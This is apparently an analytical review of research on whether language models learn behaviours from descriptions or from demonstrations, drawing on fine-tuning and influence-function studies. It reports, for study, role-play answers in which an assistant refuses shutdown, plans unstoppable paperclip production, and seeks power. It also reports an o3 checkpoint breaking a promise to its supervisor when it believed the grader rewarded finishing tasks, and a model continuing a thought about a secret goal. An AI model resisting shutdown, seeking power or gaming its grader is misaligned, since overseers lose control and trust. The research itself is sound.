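$$\mathrm{DAE}_x = s_x\left(\log\frac{p_M(\text{Sure}\mid x)}{p_M(\text{Sorry}\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_D(\text{Sure}\mid x)}{p_D(\text{Sorry}\mid x)}\right)$$

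Here $x$ is the topic of the question, $p_D$ gives the probabilities of the model trained on demonstrations alone, and $p_M$ those of the model that also read descriptions. The sign $s_x$ is $+1$ if the descriptions call for advice on that topic and $-1$ if they call for refusal, so a positive value always means that the model moved as described. The unit is the nat, and a shift of 1 nat multiplies the odds by $e$. The researchers averaged over the eight topics in each run. (Their printed formula adds the topics up, but the text describes an average.)

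Over 20 runs, the mean effect was 0.58 nats, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.36. A third version of the training set added descriptions that correctly stated what the assistant does in the demonstrated cases, which should be some evidence that the other descriptions are also correct. With these added, the effect was 0.42 ± 0.36 nats, so they did not visibly increase it.

An increase of 0.58 nats multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which raises a probability of 1% (odds of 1 to 99) to about 1.8%. Meinke and Evans put the new probability at 3%, but that would take 1.1 nats, and even the top of their interval, 0.94 nats, gives only 2.5%. They called the effect very weak, and it is weaker than their conversion suggests. The same 0.58 nats would raise a probability of 50% to 64%, so descriptions could matter more where the demonstrations leave the model's probability near 50%.

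### Teachers in Italy

Meinke and Evans tested whether larger models are more affected by descriptions, using a task that base models could do. The models wrote short profiles of teachers after prompts such as "Teacher from Spain:". In the 300 demonstrations, 80% of the teachers from European countries were men and 80% of those from African countries were women, or the reverse. The models learned the pattern and applied it to countries that had no profiles in the training set.

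The descriptions covered six such countries, two each in Europe, Africa and Asia. In each pair, they described almost all teachers in one country as women and almost all in the other as men. For example, a description might state that nearly every teacher in Italy is a woman, while the profiles from France and Germany were mostly of men.

A model that followed the demonstrations would give an Italian teacher a 20% chance of being a woman. One that followed the descriptions should say about 90%. That move takes

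$$\log\frac{0.9}{0.1} - \log\frac{0.2}{0.8} \approx 3.6 \text{ nats}$$

The published effects are averages over all six countries, though, and some countries' descriptions agreed with the demonstrations. For those countries, going from 80% to 90% takes only 0.8 nats. Each pair has one country described in each direction, so the starting points cancel in the average, and a model that fully adopted the descriptions would shift by an average of $\log 9$, or about 2.2 nats. This is a fairer comparison for the published averages than 3.6 nats, which is the distance for a country like Italy.

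| Model | Effect (nats) | Effect with confirmed descriptions added | Share of 3.6 nats | Share of 2.2 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 0.4 billion parameters | 0.31 | 0.61 | 9% | 14% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 0.18 | 0.56 | 5% | 8% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 0.36 | 0.50 | 10% | 16% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 0.52 | 0.64 | 15% | 24% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 1.46 | 1.61 | 41% | 66% |
| Llama-2, 13 billion | 0.99 | 1.12 | 28% | 45% |

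The shares refer to the effect without confirmed descriptions. If the average shift applied to Italy, the largest GPT-3 model would go from 20% to 30%, and Llama-2 7B would go to 52%.

Model size made little difference. The largest GPT-3 model has over 400 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its effect was less than twice as large. With confirmed descriptions, the two effects were almost equal. The effect was bigger in the smaller Llama-2 model than in the larger one, and bigger in both than in any GPT-3 model, so something about the model family seems to matter more than size. The estimates are noisy. Each comes from eight runs, and a comparison that used only four runs of the largest GPT-3 model put its effect at 0.69.

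Meinke and Evans had expected larger models to rely more on descriptions, because Berglund and colleagues had found a clear gain with size. The results may differ because the tasks do. A chatbot that must reply with a calling code needs to know the code, which small models often don't, whereas any of these models can write "Female."

### Controls against word matching

A model could learn to write "Female" after "Italy" without understanding the descriptions, just from often seeing the two words together. The descriptions reduce this risk because half stated that almost all of a country's teachers were of one gender and half that almost none were of the other. "Male" and "female" therefore appeared about equally often beside each country, so the answers of a model that only counted words would hardly have changed.

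Meinke and Evans then changed the task in four ways. The effects below come from runs without confirmed descriptions.

| Version | GPT-3, 175 billion | Llama-2, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 1.46 |
| Prompt names the capital instead of the country | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Descriptions name only cities | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Descriptions avoid "male" and "female" | 0.35 | 1.06 |
| Profiles give the teacher's name before the gender | Not run | 0.87 |

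Some of the effect remained when prompts named a capital city instead of the country, even though the cities had appeared in neither profiles nor descriptions. The effect therefore doesn't require the country's name. But in Llama-2 7B it fell by three quarters, so much of what that model had learned was tied to the name.

In the next version, the descriptions mentioned only a country's largest cities, and the prompt named the country. No description paired the country's name with a gender, so the model could connect the two only by associating the cities with their country. The effect shrank, which is reasonable because what is true of teachers in Milan may not be true of teachers elsewhere in Italy.

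Replacing "male" and "female" with words such as "men" and "women" prevents a model from simply copying the output word. The larger models kept most of their effect, except for Llama-2 13B, which fell from 0.99 to 0.37. The smallest GPT-3 model fell from 0.31 to 0.02, so its original result may have been little more than word matching.

The reordered profiles began with a name, which usually settles the gender before the model writes it, so the descriptions had to affect gender by changing which names the model chose. Measuring this took 1,000 sampled profiles for each of 12 countries, so the researchers ran this test only on Llama-2 7B. The estimate of 0.87 is rough because the model sometimes recited a description instead of writing a profile, and because the researchers had to cap the odds for some countries where every profile had the same gender.

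A looser association, such as one between Italy and women, could persist through most of these changes. The balanced wording is the best evidence against that, because by association alone, a statement that Italy has hardly any male teachers would link Italy to men. The models evidently used the meaning of the sentences, at least a little.

### Sun in November

Meinke and Evans found a similar result with weather reports. They trained the largest GPT-3 model on 300 reports following a trend in which the chance of rain rose steadily from 20% in January to 80% in December, but left out the reports for November and December. The descriptions stated that one of these months was almost always sunny and the other almost always rainy. They also ran the task with the trend reversed. Without descriptions, the model filled the gap with values between those for October and January. Adding descriptions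 shifted its predictions by 0.34 ± 0.17 nats, enough to turn a 20% chance into 26%. The interval may be too narrow because it treats the two months measured in each model as independent.

Two variations make this harder to interpret. In one, rain was likely in every other month. The model learned the months it saw but did not extend the pattern to November and December, and descriptions moved the model by 0.33 ± 0.24. In the other, rain was likely in every other year. Models extended that pattern to new years, and descriptions had no measurable effect (−0.01 ± 0.22 over four runs).

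In the teacher task, descriptions affected models' outputs even though the models extended the demonstrated pattern to new countries. This is evidence that descriptions can work even where demonstrations leave no gap. The result for years surprised Meinke and Evans, who did not explain it.

### A few conflicting demonstrations

Three years later, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a much larger experiment, reported in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They had models act as dispatchers who assign ships' crews to trading runs. Some models first trained on documents about AI dispatchers that follow an invented charter of fairness rules, others on documents about dispatchers that pick the cheapest crew, and a control group on unrelated text. All of them then trained on 8,192 demonstrations in which the fair choice was also the cheapest, so the demonstrations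 were consistent with either motive.

When the two motives later conflicted, the 110-billion-parameter model GLM-4.5-Air chose the charter's crew 90% of the time if it had been trained on 190 million tokens of charter documents, and 37% if it had been trained on unrelated text. The researchers then replaced 164 of the demonstrations (2%) with ones that favored the cheapest crew over the charter's. The rate for the model trained on charter documents fell to 13%.

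On the scale that Meinke and Evans used, the documents still had an effect after the 164 demonstrations, so Baines and colleagues go too far in describing it as erased. The control model fell as well, to 5%. The documents raised the log odds of the charter's crew against the cheapest one by about 3 nats before the demonstrations and about 1.1 nats afterwards. The demonstrations moved the charter model by 4.4 nats. These figures are approximate because Baines and colleagues trained only one model per condition.

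The model trained with the conflicting demonstrations could still recite the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so a developer who only asked it about its rules would not have noticed any difference.

About half of the charter documents contained worked examples, so the 90% figure does not come from descriptions alone. Baines and colleagues therefore trained two versions of a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, one on the usual mixture of charter documents and one on a collection of equal length with no worked examples. They then trained both versions on only the ambiguous demonstrations.

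| Documents read first | Chose the charter's crew |
|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 22% |
| Charter, descriptions only | 37% |
| Charter, half with worked examples | 65% |

The "descriptions only" collection produced about a third of the gain. Few experiments come this close to a matched comparison, though neither collection consisted only of worked examples, and the "descriptions only" label is not strictly accurate. A sample memo from that collection includes a small worked example, in which two crews tie on earlier criteria and the crew with three deferrals this quarter takes precedence over the crew with one. If many of the descriptive documents contain such passages, pure description would account for a smaller share of the gain.

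### When descriptions move a model a long way

Descriptions do not always have small effects. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer, Meinke and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on what they believe their grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training. The researchers trained two copies of a model on documents with opposite content and compared the copies. One set of documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other stated that the grader rewards honesty and that the leadership prefers finishing the task.

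In the test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to its supervisor and finishing a task. A late version of OpenAI's o3, taken from a training run without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time after the first set and 9% after the second, a difference of 4.2 nats in log-odds. An earlier version from the same run broke it 40% of the time after the first set and 24% after the second, a difference of about 0.7 nats.

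These gaps compare one description with its opposite, whereas the direction-adjusted effect compares one description with none, so the gaps should be roughly halved for a fair comparison. Even after halving, the late version moved more than any model in the 2023 experiments. This is probably partly because it could reason in writing before it acted, and often mentioned the conflict in that reasoning, while Meinke and Evans mostly looked at the first word of the reply. There were also no fresh demonstrations to counteract the documents' effect.

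One advantage of using two opposite sets, rather than adding descriptions to one copy only, is that comparing the copies removes any effect the sets share. In the earlier version of o3, both sets lowered the rate of broken promises, perhaps because both mentioned honesty so often. A comparison with the untrained model would have combined this shared effect with the effect of what the documents claimed about the grader.

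### The price of a description in a prompt

In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) worked out a single rate for converting between descriptions and demonstrations in prompts. They define a description's value as the number of extra demonstrations that would reduce a predictor's error by the same amount.

They derive this value for a problem in which the predictor must learn $d$ unknown numbers, the weights of a linear formula. Each demonstration is one input with its noisy output. The description is a guess at the weights, with precision $c$, which is one over the variance of each guess. Suppose that the predictor otherwise knows almost nothing. With the description alone its expected squared error is $d/c$, and with $t$ demonstrations alone it is $d/(t-d-1)$. The two are equal when

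$$t = c + d + 1$$

With five weights and a precision of 100, the description is worth about 106 demonstrations.

This assumes the description is certain to be about the right task. If its probability $p$ of being relevant is below 1, its value before any demonstrations cannot exceed roughly $p^2 d$, however precise it is. A 10% chance of irrelevance cuts the value in the example from 106 demonstrations to fewer than 5. Once the prompt also has 100 demonstrations, the predictor can check the description against them, and the description's value rises to about 84 demonstrations.

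Nguyen and colleagues also asked language models to predict numbers from prompts that stated how precise a description was. For an ideal predictor, the most precise description was equivalent to 34.6 demonstrations. None of the five models tested without reasoning got even a third of that benefit from it. With reasoning, four of six models came close to the ideal predictor's error.

These figures don't carry over to training. The language models were given the description in their prompts and their weights never changed, so there was no training document for an influence method to score. Cook and colleagues did measure the rate at which descriptions substitute for demonstrations in training, using program code, but their result depends on their first stage.

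The theory suggests that an ideal predictor would give a source more weight after it had been proved right, so confirmed descriptions should have a larger effect. In the teacher task, confirmation doubled or tripled the effect in the two smallest models but barely changed it in the others. In the medical task, it did not increase the effect at all. Fine-tuning does not seem to consistently give more weight to descriptions from sources that have been proved right.

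### Known answers for influence scores

Meinke and Evans discuss influence functions as another approach to their question, but they retrained their models instead of computing influence scores. Their experiments are useful for testing such scores because the retraining already measured the effect of the descriptions.

The test would start from a Llama-2 model trained on both kinds of document. GPT-3 would be unsuitable because computing influence scores requires the model's gradients, and the researchers could fine-tune GPT-3 only through OpenAI's service. The query would be the log-probability of "Sure" minus that of "Sorry" after a question about a topic such as an ear. Adding up the scores of all the descriptions estimates how much they changed this difference, in the same unit as the direction-adjusted effect. If the method works, the sum should have the right sign for each topic and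 roughly the right size on average.

An exact match is unlikely. The 200 wordings of each description are near-duplicates, so their summed scores would probably be too low, and the retraining results are noisy. An interval of ±0.36 over 20 runs implies that single runs scatter around the mean by almost 0.8 nats, which is more than the effect. The teacher task on Llama-2 7B would be a better test because its effect is larger, at 1.46 nats.

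Negated statements would be especially informative, because a method that responds mainly to shared words would give them the wrong sign. "There are scarcely any male teachers in Italy" makes a woman more likely as the next Italian teacher, but the word it shares with the possible answers is "male." The retraining runs measured positive and negated statements together, so measuring the effect of the negated ones would require training new models on each half separately.

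The design also includes no model trained on the descriptions without the demonstrations, so the effect of adding demonstrations to descriptions is unknown. Meinke and Evans conclude that demonstrations have the larger influence because the models mostly kept following them. That seems right for the behavior as a whole, but it gives no figure to compare with the summed scores of the 24 chats. The two charter collections could provide part of the missing comparison, since they differ mainly in whether they include worked examples and Gemma's weights are public, but Baines and colleagues did not compute influence scores for them either.

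## Role-play answers traced to fiction and to articles about AI

Unlike Meinke and Evans, Grosse and colleagues computed influence scores for three answers in which an early version of Anthropic's assistant talked like a dangerous AI. However, they had no independent record of where those answers came from. They also computed the scores on four pretrained models, with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters, that were all smaller than the model that gave the answers.

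### Refusing a shutdown

In the first exchange, a user says an experiment is over and asks the assistant to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses and says it enjoys living and learning. The table lists the ten most influential documents for the 52-billion-parameter model and what each one shows or states.

| Rank | Document | Relation to the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hal's crew prepares to leave without it | Shows an AI that seems lonely |
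| 2 | A man is close to death in a desert | Shows a human trying to survive |
| 3 | Geometric shapes discuss a one-dimensional world | Neither |
| 4 | A commentary attacks a US intelligence report on jihadism | Neither |
| 5 | A chatbot's scripted replies about its emotions | Shows a machine denying that it has feelings |
| 6 | Aliens consider whether to exterminate humanity | Shows a threat to survival, but no AI |
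| 7 | A home assistant stops its owner from buying a takeaway | Shows an AI refusing an order |
| 8 | A car dealer loses a truck and $40,000 | Neither |
| 9 | Commenters talk to a machine intelligence from space | Shows an AI talking about itself |
| 10 | An argument that nobody may take your bone marrow without your consent | States a rule about refusing consent |

Grosse and colleagues describe the influential documents as largely science fiction in which an AI behaves in a humanlike or lifelike way. The top ten fit this description only loosely. Four have an artificial speaker, and one of those is a chatbot's script file, not a story. None of the ten shows an AI refusing a shutdown, though the home assistant comes closest, since it won't unlock the front door and has frozen its owner's bank cards for his own good. The list therefore contains no demonstrations if the behavior is "an AI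 refuses to be shut down," but three or four if it is "an AI acts as if it were alive."

The chatbot file got one of the highest positive scores, although it shows something like the opposite of the behavior. Its format, a prompt followed by a machine's reply about its inner life, is closer to the query's than anything else on the list, but the replies deny fear, hate and anger. Its many sentences beginning "I do not" may have raised its score, because the assistant's refusal has one too.

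Other documents also share wording with the answer. The assistant says that its existence "depends on the continuation of" the experiment, and the commentary on jihadism has the phrase "dependence on the continuation of." The assistant also says it would prefer to continue existing, and the aliens wonder whether to let humans "continue existing." Grosse and colleagues write that the large model's top documents share little wording with the query. That is fair for the Hal and desert documents but less so for those ranked lower.

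For the 810-million-parameter model, the top ten documents share little with the answer except wording. They include a history of the Anglican Church in America, a report on Israeli coalition politics, spam comments about cannabis oil and an article about arsenic in Bangladesh. They contain phrases such as "continue existing" and "as long as." Sorting them into descriptions and demonstrations of refusing a shutdown would be pointless.

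### Making paperclips

The second prompt asks for a plan to produce a large number of paperclips and tells the assistant to think like a superintelligent, goal-directed agent. The assistant's seven-step plan includes defending the factory against attempts to shut down production and continuing until resources run out. It closely follows the "paperclip maximizer," an old thought experiment about an AI that pursues a trivial goal with catastrophic results.

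Grosse and colleagues report that the large model's top documents were almost entirely articles about the catastrophic risks of powerful AI. They published the top five, and only the last two clearly fit:

1. An essay about a video game in which the player is an AI that makes paperclips
2. A philosophy paper arguing that we may live in a computer simulation
3. An interview about abolishing suffering, which mentions superintelligence
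4. An article on how an AI might hide its abilities to protect itself
5. An explanation of why an AI told to make paperclips would try to gain power

The summary probably fits a longer list of documents better. In *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Roger Grosse said that the top 20 were mostly things like posts on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, and that many discussed the paperclip maximizer itself.

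The fifth document is about as clear an example of description as ordinary text offers. It states that such an AI would have an incentive to turn every atom in the universe into paperclips, but shows no AI doing so. The essay on the game is much harder to label. It addresses the player as "you" and recounts how you upgrade your probes, defeat your rivals and convert the last gram of matter. Because it narrates an AI pursuing paperclips at any cost, it could count as a demonstration, as a novel would. But it is also a critic's account of a game and contains no AI answering a request for a plan.

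The fourth document runs from the article on AI straight into a summary of a paper about gender and climate change, so its score covers both.

For the 810-million-parameter model, the top document was mostly the word "paper," repeated hundreds of times. Others were instructions for setting up a server and a request for advice about dating two men. The writer of that request lists her options with hyphens, as the assistant does in its plan. Because the query is the probability of the whole completion, a document can gain influence by making the punctuation more likely.

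The page of "paper" scored 0.910, and the article on AI scored 0.075 for the large model. On Grosse and colleagues' scale, one more copy of the page would multiply the completion's probability by about 2.5, and one more copy of the article would multiply it by about 1.08. A high score is therefore not evidence that a document is related to the behavior.

### Wanting power

The third prompt is just "What are your goals?" The assistant replies that it wants to become superintelligent, acquire as many resources as possible, and defend itself against humans and other hostile agents.

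The large model's top document is an article about AI risk. It explains that a machine with a purpose will want to preserve itself, because it can't achieve the purpose if it is dead, and that a robot sent to fetch coffee might disable its own off switch. The article is a description, but a borderline one, because the hypothetical robot is more specific than a general statement about machines, though not quite an instance of the behavior.

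The small model's top document is a jumble of text about hacking Minecraft servers. It describes the aim of a game as gathering resources, surviving, and defending yourself against "the environment and other hostile players," which is very close to the assistant's wording.

Grosse and colleagues also restricted the calculation to one third of the large model's layers at a time and reranked the 10,000 documents with the highest overall scores. With only the middle layers, the article with the coffee robot came first again. With only the upper layers, the top document was a management text about organizations that "survive and thrive," a phrase from the assistant's answer. With only the lower layers, it was a piece on fake video containing the word "superintelligent." A method that scored only the last layers to save compute might miss the article and return the management text.

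This query looks like the best candidate for a behavior learned from descriptions, since the model would have to turn a claim about machines in general into a statement about itself. But the evidence is limited, because apart from the layer-by-layer results, Grosse and colleagues published only one of the large model's documents for this query. They hired crowdworkers to judge the relevance of top documents for seven queries, which included none of these three.

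### Larger models and shared meaning

The same change with model size appears in other queries. In one, a user claims to have a disorder that makes true statements look false, and the assistant plays along by naming Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister. The small model's top 50 documents all contained words from the answer, such as "Nickelback." The large model's top 50 contained political satire, fake news and parodies, which demonstrate the kind of writing the assistant produced.

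In another role-play answer, the assistant turns down a deal that would let it be slightly harmful now in exchange for being very harmless later. The large model's top document was about designing safe objectives for a cleaning robot, so it was closer to describing the behavior than demonstrating it. According to the crowdworkers, only three of the top six documents concerned AI, while the others were about emissions trading, a professional internet troll and a slug that believes it is a snail.

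The best evidence that the large model's scores reflect meaning comes from translation. Grosse and colleagues translated the shutdown exchange into Korean and Turkish, then measured the influence of the ten English documents on the translated answers. The documents had almost no influence in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size. Grosse said in his talk that in the largest model it was as strong as on the English answer. Word matching cannot explain this, because the English documents share hardly any words with the Korean answer.

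Model size matters less for simple facts. When the query was a statement that the Consumer Price Index measures inflation, even the small model's top-scoring documents often contained that fact. For behaviors like these three, though, a small model would be a poor choice for testing whether influence scores can separate descriptions from demonstrations, because its scores mostly reflect words shared by the query and the document.

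One filtering step could also favor demonstrations. Grosse and colleagues treated a document as spurious if its influence was concentrated on very few tokens. They measured this by

$$\frac{\lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert_2}{\lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert_1} > \frac{2}{3}$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ lists the influence of each token. The top part is the square root of the sum of squares, and the bottom part is the sum of absolute values. If the influence falls equally on $k$ tokens, the ratio is $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.71 for two tokens and 0.58 for three. The rule would therefore discard a document whose influence falls equally on two tokens and keep one with three.

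The filter would probably keep a German chat but might remove the Pangolin sentence, whose influence could come almost entirely from the word "German." Grosse and colleagues say they don't know whether such concentrated scores are errors or real effects.

### Imitation against planning

Grosse and colleagues asked whether the assistant talked this way because it combined phrases from its training text without regard to their meaning, planned how to achieve its character's goals, or did something in between. They conclude that it imitated its training data at a fairly abstract level.

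"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" makes a good case that the model did not copy its role-play answers from training documents. The study found no near-identical sentences, and its separate search of documents with high word overlap should have turned some up. The case against planning is weaker, as the paper acknowledges. It argues that a planning model's most influential documents should have included texts about complex plans, and none did. But a general ability to plan could come from a huge number of documents whose individual effects are too small to rank near the top. It might also depend on complex circuits that form during training, which, according to the paper, influence functions would probably miss.

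Grosse made a better argument in his talk, where he said that asking the same question about staplers does not produce this sort of response. This suggests the model had absorbed the paperclip story, because a model that reasoned from its goal to the means should defend a stapler factory just as fiercely. Grosse gave no figures, so it is unclear how consistent the difference was.

Grosse and colleagues use "imitation" for learning from descriptions as well as from examples. The word fits a story in which an AI refuses an order better than it fits an article on AI risk. The article contains no first-person answer to imitate, so the model would have to apply the article's claims about AI to the character it is playing.

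### What the lists leave open

The lists are not enough to show that the shutdown answer came from demonstrations and the other two from descriptions, partly because they depend on which documents were in the pretraining data. That data probably contained many articles about paperclip maximizers and few chats in which an AI lays out a paperclip plan, so descriptions could fill the top ranks even if a single demonstration had a larger effect than a single description.

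The search also covered only a fraction of the data. If the full corpus held 50 such chats and the search covered a random 1% of it, the chance of missing all 50 would be $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%.

No one retrained a model to test whether either kind of document was necessary. The fourth paperclip document scored 0.075, so the first four have a combined score of at least 0.3, and deleting them should reduce the probability of the completion by a quarter or more. But that is the probability of one exact text. The model could still produce the same plan in other words, so even if the prediction were exactly right, it would not show that the behavior depended on those documents.

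A real test would be to pretrain one large model without the articles on AI risk and another without the fiction, then ask both the same questions. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) has since reported results from models trained on text about AI misconduct. It would take much less compute to write an article stating that AIs resist shutdown and a chat in which one does, then compute each text's score for the shutdown query. Grosse and colleagues scored invented sentences this way to study word order, but not role-play.

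Even then, the results would concern only pretraining. Grosse and colleagues say their scores show how a response became part of the model's "initial repertoire" before fine-tuning, not why the assistant gave that response rather than another. If the fine-tuning chats included similar replies, this search could not have found them. The calculation also held the attention layers fixed. These layers carry information between tokens, so they may help the model stay in character through a long reply.

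### Newer models

No published study seems to have repeated the role-play analysis on a newer model. Later work has used influence functions for other purposes. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) applied them to reasoning questions. The research institute Ai2 describes a study of Olmo 3 that adds up influence scores by kind of writing to see which kinds support which benchmark abilities. The researchers needed a model with public training data to confirm that it had trained on the documents they scored. Olmo 3 would suit the shutdown query for the same reason.

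A more recent assistant also gave paperclips as its goal. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a thought about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued the sentence with "making paperclips." They consider it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training encouraged this goal, and suggest that the model drew on typical AI characters from its pretraining text. They infer this from what the model wrote and did not trace the answer to particular documents.

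Marks and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters in pretraining and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They count the Pangolin result as support, because statements about the assistant changed its behavior much as example chats do. On this account, a story told by a paperclip AI and an article about one could both shape the same character. The two kinds of document would then be partly interchangeable, so removing only one kind might leave the behavior in place.

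## Influence scores for reworded and reordered statements

The documents on the role-play lists differ in topic, length and wording, so it is hard to tell which of these raised a score. Grosse and colleagues therefore wrote their own sentences, changing one feature at a time, and computed each sentence's influence on a fixed query. The sentences were not in the training data, so the scores estimate the effect of adding them.

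### An invented president

The idea came from a query about a real fact, with the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and the completion "George Washington." The most influential documents consistently had a phrase similar to the prompt, followed by the name. In the larger models the phrasing varied a lot, but the name still came after it.

The researchers then made up a fact that no model could have learned. The prompt was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" and the completion was "Zorald Pfaff."

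| Training sentence | Influence on the name |
|---|---|
| Reworded, with the name after the office | High |
| Name removed | Near zero |
| Meaning changed | Lower |
| Unrelated | Near zero |
| Name before the office | Much lower |
| Name first, with the office removed | About the same as with the office |

An invented substance gave the same pattern, with the prompt "Gleem is composed of" and the completion "hydrogenium and oxium."

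The last two rows show why the reversed sentence had any influence. Deleting the mention of the office made no difference, so the sentence only made the unusual string "Zorald Pfaff" more likely and did not teach the model who was president.

Sindlinger and colleagues cite this study as evidence that surface structure largely drives influence scores. That fits the results on order but not those on rewording. If only surface features mattered, rewording should also have lowered the scores, but it didn't when the meaning and order stayed the same.

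### Translation in two directions

Order also matters for translation. In another query, the prompt was an English paragraph about playing frisbee with a dog, and the completion was its Mandarin translation. The top 100 documents mostly had English text followed by Mandarin.

Grosse and colleagues edited one of these documents, a text about a pop star's career, and scored three versions on the 52-billion-parameter model:

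- English followed by Mandarin: 0.116
- Mandarin followed by English: 0.030
- Mandarin only: 0.020

The first two versions are both demonstrations of translating, so a demonstration can also get a low score if it runs the wrong way.

Grosse and colleagues say that reversing these documents cut their influence at least tenfold, but in this example it fell only about fourfold. The difference may come from the Mandarin text, which contributes 0.020 by itself. Subtracting that from both scores leaves 0.096 and 0.010, which is close to a tenfold drop.

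### Reading layers and predicting layers

Grosse and colleagues suggest an explanation. A transformer processes the words it has already read from the lowest layer up and works out the details of the next word in its top layers. When a training sentence gives the office and then the name, the lower layers learn to represent the office and the upper layers learn to produce "Zorald Pfaff," which are the two abilities the model needs to complete the query.

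When the name comes first, the lower layers represent the name and the upper layers learn to produce the office. Each layer has its own weights, so a change in how the lower layers represent Zorald Pfaff does not directly change how the upper layers produce his name.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment on two-hop reasoning gives this hypothesis some support. Their small transformer failed for a similar reason, and sharing weights between its upper and lower layers fixed the failure.

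The middle layers seem less tied to particular words. Grosse and colleagues tested a query that completed "Inflation is often measured using" with "the Consumer Price Index." When they computed influence from only the lower or only the upper layers, the top document contained the name of the index. With only the middle layers, the top document was a more general article on economic indicators such as housing prices and consumer confidence. A description that shares no words with a behavior might still affect it through these layers.

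### Descriptions without the answer

Grosse and colleagues did not score descriptions of a chatbot, so we can only infer how their results apply to them. The sentence "Pangolin answers in German" contains no German, so training on it does not teach the upper layers to produce the German words that the query measures. It could therefore score near zero, like the Astrobia sentence without the name.

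If so, the score could be badly misleading. In Berglund and colleagues' deletion test, only the model trained on the Pangolin descriptions discovered the reward for writing in German, so descriptions with no German in them can evidently matter.

The Astrobia test is an imperfect comparison because deleting "Zorald Pfaff" removes both the words of the answer and the information about who was president, and either loss could explain the near-zero score. The Pangolin sentence lacks the words but keeps the information. A closer test would use a sentence that identifies the right person without naming him, such as by a nickname the model already associates with him.

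Larger models also seem to rely less on shared words, since the influence of English documents on the Korean shutdown answer grew with model size. The Pangolin sentence may therefore get a fair score in large models but not in small ones. Still, this evidence is indirect, because most of those English documents were not rules that the model had to put into practice.

Berglund and colleagues' chatbots would make a good test because their descriptions differ in how much of the chatbot's reply they contain. The Quokka description includes the whole reply, so it should score well even if the method mostly matches words. The Raccoon description gives the rule that the chatbot replies with antonyms, but none of its replies. If a model had learned both behaviors, but Quokka's description scored high and Raccoon's scored near zero, the method would be giving Raccoon's description too low a score.

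The order effect should also apply to descriptions. "Pangolin answers in German" puts the name before the language, as does a prompt that names Pangolin followed by a reply in German. "Want German? Talk to Pangolin" trains the model to produce the name after the language, so it should score lower. Rewordings of the same fact could therefore have very different scores.

### One training step at a time

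Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, measured influence directly. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, on each of a set of short sentences and recorded how much the loss changed on all the others. The sentences used invented words so that the model could not already know the facts. The results are averages over 10 sets of words.

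The researchers found "strong word dependence and weak meaning dependence." For example, they trained the model on "a klarbu is a pimjon" and "all pimjons have a greev." This barely changed the probability of "a klarbu has a greev," which follows from the two sentences, or of "a klarbu does not have a greev," which contradicts them. Training on "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" made "A is bigger than C" and "C is bigger than A" equally likely.

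Putting both comparisons in one training sentence helped somewhat. Putting the facts in the prompt worked much better, although word order still mattered more than it should have. The model could evidently follow much of the logic when the prompt included the facts.

This looks like independent confirmation that training itself depends on words, but it is less independent than it seems. For a small training step with learning rate $\eta$, the change in the loss on a query $q$ after training on a document $d$ is

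$$\Delta \mathcal{L}(q) \approx -\eta\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(q)^\top \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(d)$$

Apart from the factor $\eta$ and the sign, this is the influence formula without the curvature matrix. Matelsky and colleagues used a learning rate of one millionth and about one step per sentence, so they measured nearly the same local quantity that influence functions estimate. Their results provide little evidence about what a model learns from hundreds of documents over thousands of steps.

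The scoring method also made the influence scores likely to depend on shared words. The researchers computed the loss over the whole test sentence, so training on any sentence about a klarbu could improve the prediction of the strange word "klarbu" in every other sentence, whether true or false. Grosse and colleagues computed the loss only over the completion. This difference may explain why reversing a statement had a large effect in their test but little effect for Phi-3.

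The ideal result for a reversed sentence also differs between the two studies. If Zorald Pfaff was the first president, then the first president was Zorald Pfaff, so ideally both orders would have a similar influence. But "all squares are rectangles" does not imply that all rectangles are squares, and Matelsky and colleagues hoped the model would distinguish the two statements.

### Does training have the same limits?

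A low influence score can mean that the method missed an effect or that there was no effect to find. For reversed statements, the low scores seem to reflect a limit of the model rather than of the method. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports that models fine-tuned on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A." Llama-1 models probably did worse than chance on reversed questions. The paper used ordinary fine-tuning rather than a local estimate of influence, and it describes Grosse and colleagues' results as complementary evidence.

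So a low influence score for a reversed statement is probably right, at least for that kind of model. Later work suggests that not all models have this limit. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) concerns models that learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next one. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) presents a remedy for models that predict the next word.

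Some of the dependence on wording also comes from the model. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' internal representations of a sentence, its paraphrase and a different sentence with many of the same words. In both pretrained and instruction-tuned models, the original sentence's representation was sometimes closer to that of the sentence with shared words than to that of the paraphrase. An influence method that uses such a model's gradients would probably also sometimes rank shared wording above shared meaning.

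The missing answer is a different case, because the influence scores may well not match the effect of training. Models do learn to act on such descriptions, perhaps through gradual changes over many documents, and a local estimate would miss those changes. Grosse and colleagues say explicitly that their word-order experiments concern influence functions, not the full training procedure.

### Copied wording and long documents

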